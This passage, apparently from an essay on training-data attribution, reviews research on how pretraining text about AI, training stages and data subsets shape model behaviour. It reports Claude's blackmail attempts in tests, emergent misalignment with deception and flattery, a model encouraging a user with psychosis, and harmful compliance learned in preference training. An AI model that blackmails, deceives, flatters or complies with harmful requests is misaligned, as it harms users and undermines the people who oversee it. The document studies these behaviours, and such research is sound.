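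Anthropic was less cautious in its public summary. *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) quotes a post in which the company said it believed the "original source" of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. According to Futurism's *Blame Game*, the post also said that post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either. The experiments support the claim about post-training better than the claim about internet text, because they compared stages of training but never removed the text that portrays AI as evil.

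### Changing what pre-training data say about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from unfiltered data. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with text that portrayed other intelligent non-human beings negatively. Two more learned from the unfiltered data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

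The investigators tested the models on questions that offered one good action and one bad one. Some questions came from articles and had also inspired the invented documents. The others came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
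| Unfiltered, plus documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

This is the most direct evidence that text about AI affects how a model expects an AI to behave. The drop from 45% to 31% came from removing text about AI, without adding any text meant to counteract it. But the filter removed discussion of AI in general, not just stories about evil AIs, and it flagged more than 9% of the pre-training text. Tice and colleagues replaced the flagged documents by repeating others from the filtered collection. The 14-point difference therefore measures the effect of training on ordinary discussion of AI rather than on repeated text about other things.

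The evidence about evil AIs in particular is weaker. Adding documents about them raised the rate by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. A model choosing at random between the two options would score 50%, so a score of 51% shows little preference for bad behaviour.

Tice and colleagues also combined the filter with the documents about good AIs, which worked about as well as the documents alone. Filtering therefore made a large difference only without those documents. When two factors interact like this, each one's share of the effect depends on the rule used to divide it. The interaction may partly be a floor effect, since a rate of 9% leaves less room for improvement than one of 45%.

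Later training changed the results. After identical post-training, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given documents about good AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time and the unfiltered model 34% of the time. The model given documents about bad AIs had done slightly worse than the unfiltered model before post-training, but now did better. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to remove. If so, whether those documents make a model better or worse depends on the training that follows.

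Each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced graphics processor, so Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind. Their error bars reflect differences between eight versions of the prompt, not between random seeds. The drop to 9% is probably too large to be due to the seed, but a change of six points could be due to it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same invented documents with a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on documents about good AIs and another on documents about bad AIs, each set about 340 million tokens, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and programming, without any safety training.

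On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the model that had learned from good AIs and the one that had learned from bad AIs usually got similar scores, and both did at least as well as the third model. When the models had to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

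The blackmail test is the most relevant to Anthropic's claim. The model trained on documents about good AIs blackmailed less than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, but both blackmailed substantially less than the model with no extra documents. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may have made AI safety more prominent to the model.

The experiment shows that we can't infer the effect of a text from whether the AI in it behaves well. It does not refute Anthropic's explanation, because it added text instead of removing it, and because the invented documents often explain why the AI rejected the other option, which most science fiction doesn't.

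### OLMo 3, stage by stage

An investigator with a copy of the model from the end of each training stage can ask the simpler question of when its values changed. The developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, released the training data and these intermediate copies, which let researchers measure the values of its seven-billion-weight version after each stage.

The researchers used 43,960 requests, each forcing a choice between two of 265 values. For instance, a model might have to favour either caution or a user's freedom to decide. Another language model judged which value each response favoured, and they combined the judgements into a ranking, much as chess players are ranked from the results of their games.

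The ranking changed most in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions made the model more cautious, and preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better, made it less cautious again. An earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning changed the ranking less, and reinforcement learning changed it least, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

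These are facts about one actual run, and they do not depend on an attribution method. But the change during a stage is not that stage's share of the final value. Preference training reduced caution that fine-tuning had just increased, so with different fine-tuning there might have been less to reduce. The same problem arises in the honesty example, where all the credit in the ledger goes to either the documents or the dialogues, whichever comes second.

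The researchers then tried to predict the changes from the data. They represented each training example by the direction in which it would push the network's internal activity, averaged these directions over the dataset, and compared the average with a direction for each value. Most of the predicted rankings correlated positively with the actual changes, but the researchers consider the results inconclusive.

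Using only 1% of the data gave similar predictions. If the predictions had depended on a few rare documents, the sample would usually have missed them. The similar predictions suggest that the lessons were spread widely through the data, as with the 1,000 similar documents in the earlier example, and that no single document was necessary. This evidence is indirect because the researchers used the 1% to calculate predictions and did not train a model on it.

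Investigators also found that after preference training, the model would encourage a user who showed signs of psychosis. An attribution method gave the highest score to a training pair that favoured complying with a request, which seems to make sense. But it gave the lowest score to a pair that favoured refusing, and it did not explain why the first kind of pair had outweighed the second. Some example must get the highest score for any behaviour, so the existence of a top-ranked example is no evidence that the behaviour came from a few examples.

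The researchers also trained the model on pairs in which the preferred response was safer than the rejected one, and the model became less safe. The preferred responses were still much more harmful than what the model would have written itself. Someone who read only the pairs, without knowing this baseline, would have predicted the opposite effect.

### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues could check their attributions because they fine-tuned small models on data they understood. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. To measure emergent misalignment, they had another language model score each trained model's "evilness" from 0 to 100. They ranked the training examples with several attribution methods, removed those at one end of the ranking, and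 retrained the model.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the score in every case. This supports the claim that the score depended on those examples as a group. Kowal and colleagues did not remove examples one at a time, so they could not tell whether it depended on any particular one.

Kowal and colleagues also trained models on only the highest-ranked 10–20% of the examples, and some became more malicious than models trained on the full dataset. For insecure code, they report a score of around 1% with the full dataset and around 10% with the selected examples. They conclude that a small fraction of the data can dominate the result.

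If the selected examples produce a score of 10 alone but the full dataset produces a score of 1, the remaining examples must have been suppressing most of the effect. We therefore cannot treat the 10 as the selected examples' share of the full dataset's score. Similarly, the study of OLMo 3 found that the model became more cautious when trained on only the more cautious half of a set of conversations than when trained on all of them. In both the experiment and this study, the result depended on the balance between data that pushed in opposite directions.

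The attribution methods gave partly different results about which examples mattered. In three of the four datasets, scores from Kowal and colleagues' method had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 with those from ordinary influence functions. Yet filtering with either method reduced the malice, though their method reduced it more. Reducing a trait by removing a list of examples therefore does not show that the list is the only correct one, since several lists may work if many examples have the same effect on the model.

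They also tested real data, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evilness score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that one simple method ranked as safest gave the same score for following instructions and an evilness score of 0.8, so the other 95% was redundant for learning to follow instructions. The difference in evilness is small on a scale of 100, but it suggests that a dataset can be highly redundant for one disposition and less so for another.

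### Whether a value is a single effect

The study of OLMo 3 gives reasons to doubt that a model's respect for intellectual property is a distinct thing with its own causes, as investigators assume when they ask what caused it. In the study's tests, a model could often show a value by refusing a request. Refusing to copy a book counted as respect for intellectual property, and refusing to help with a dangerous stunt counted as concern for safety. The researchers found that how readily a model refused could largely explain how its values ranked, and that this held for many well-known models. Values that involved refusal tended to rank high in Claude models and low in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

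Suppose that a measured value m is made up of two parts:

m = a × r + s,

where r is the model's general tendency to refuse, a is how much the test depends on refusal, and s is whatever is specific to the value. Let a be 0.5. One group of training data consists of refusals of dangerous requests and raises r by 0.4. Another consists of essays on copyright and raises s by 0.1. The refusals then raise the measured respect for intellectual property by 0.2, twice as much as the essays do, although they never mention copyright. If the investigator instead uses questions that no model would refuse, a is 0 and the essays get all the credit.

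The researchers wrote new questions and model answers that avoided refusals. The values still tended to move together, though less strongly. When the researchers examined how models represented the values internally, they found one main direction that ran from cautious to incautious and another from emotion to logic. Datasets of bad medical, financial and sporting advice all pushed a model in nearly the same direction.

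A much larger set of experiments suggests the same thing. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Training on narrowly flawed data often increased many kinds of misbehaviour at once. The results depended more on the dataset than on the model or the kind of misbehaviour. To predict the results before training, they had a language model read each dataset and rate how strongly it encouraged each kind. A dataset's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds that increased.

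A model may become more deceptive because of data that contain no deception but are badly flawed in some other way. When training on one dataset increases ten related kinds of misbehaviour, the increases may reflect one broad change that shows up in ten tests, so it would be a mistake to count them as ten separate discoveries about the dataset.

But one broad tendency doesn't account for everything. In OpenAI's experiment with the o4-mini-sized model, documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs had opposite effects on questions close to those documents, but usually had similar effects in realistic conversations. When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious examples from a real collection of conversations, scores on multiple-choice questions usually improved, but there was no clear improvement in open-ended conversations. If every test measured a single quantity called "alignment",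 these results should have agreed.

An investigator can ask which data changed the model's broad tendency, and separately which data changed the specific value by more than that broad change would predict. These may be different data. The boundary between the tendency and the value depends partly on the tests used.

### Stages, sources and single documents

Investigators have found firmer evidence about which stages of training produced a disposition than about which sources of data did, and very little about single documents. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) provide evidence at all three levels in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. They studied OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, and found that it sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

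Comparing copies of the model from before and after preference training showed that the habit appeared during that stage. The earlier copy almost never complied with harmful requests, with or without an added instruction, while the later copy complied with about 7% of those that included one. The evidence about pre-training in the blackmail case is less direct, because it comes from experimental models and not from successive copies of Claude 4.

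To find the source, Xiao and Aranguri searched the 378,341 pairs of responses used in preference training. The responses came from 20 language models and were graded by another model, which in some pairs rated a harmful answer above a refusal. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses, as represented inside the network, matched the change in the model's behaviour. They then removed the top 30,000 pairs and repeated preference training from the same starting point.

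Removing the selected pairs reduced the rate of harmful responses by about 62%, to 2.9%. Switching which response was preferred in those pairs reduced it by 78%, to 1.7%. Removing or switching the same number of pairs chosen by two other methods had less effect, so it is unlikely that just any large change to the data would have worked equally well. As with the rewritten answers in the refusal experiments, the larger effect of switching does not measure how much the original labels had contributed.

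This evidence is stronger than that for the source of the goblins or the blackmail, because Xiao and Aranguri changed the suspect data and retrained the model. Even so, the 30,000 pairs make up 8% of the dataset, and the habit did not disappear without them. The remaining 2.9% could come from similar pairs that the ranking missed or from something else in the data. The confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs.

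The same results show why claims about one document are much harder to test. Removing 30,000 pairs lowered the rate by about 4.7 percentage points, an average of less than 0.0002 points per pair. Xiao and Aranguri measured each rate with 12,000 responses, so each has a standard error of at least 0.15 points, nearly 1,000 times that average. A few pairs may have mattered far more than the rest, but an experiment of this size could detect a single pair's effect only if it were thousands of times the average.
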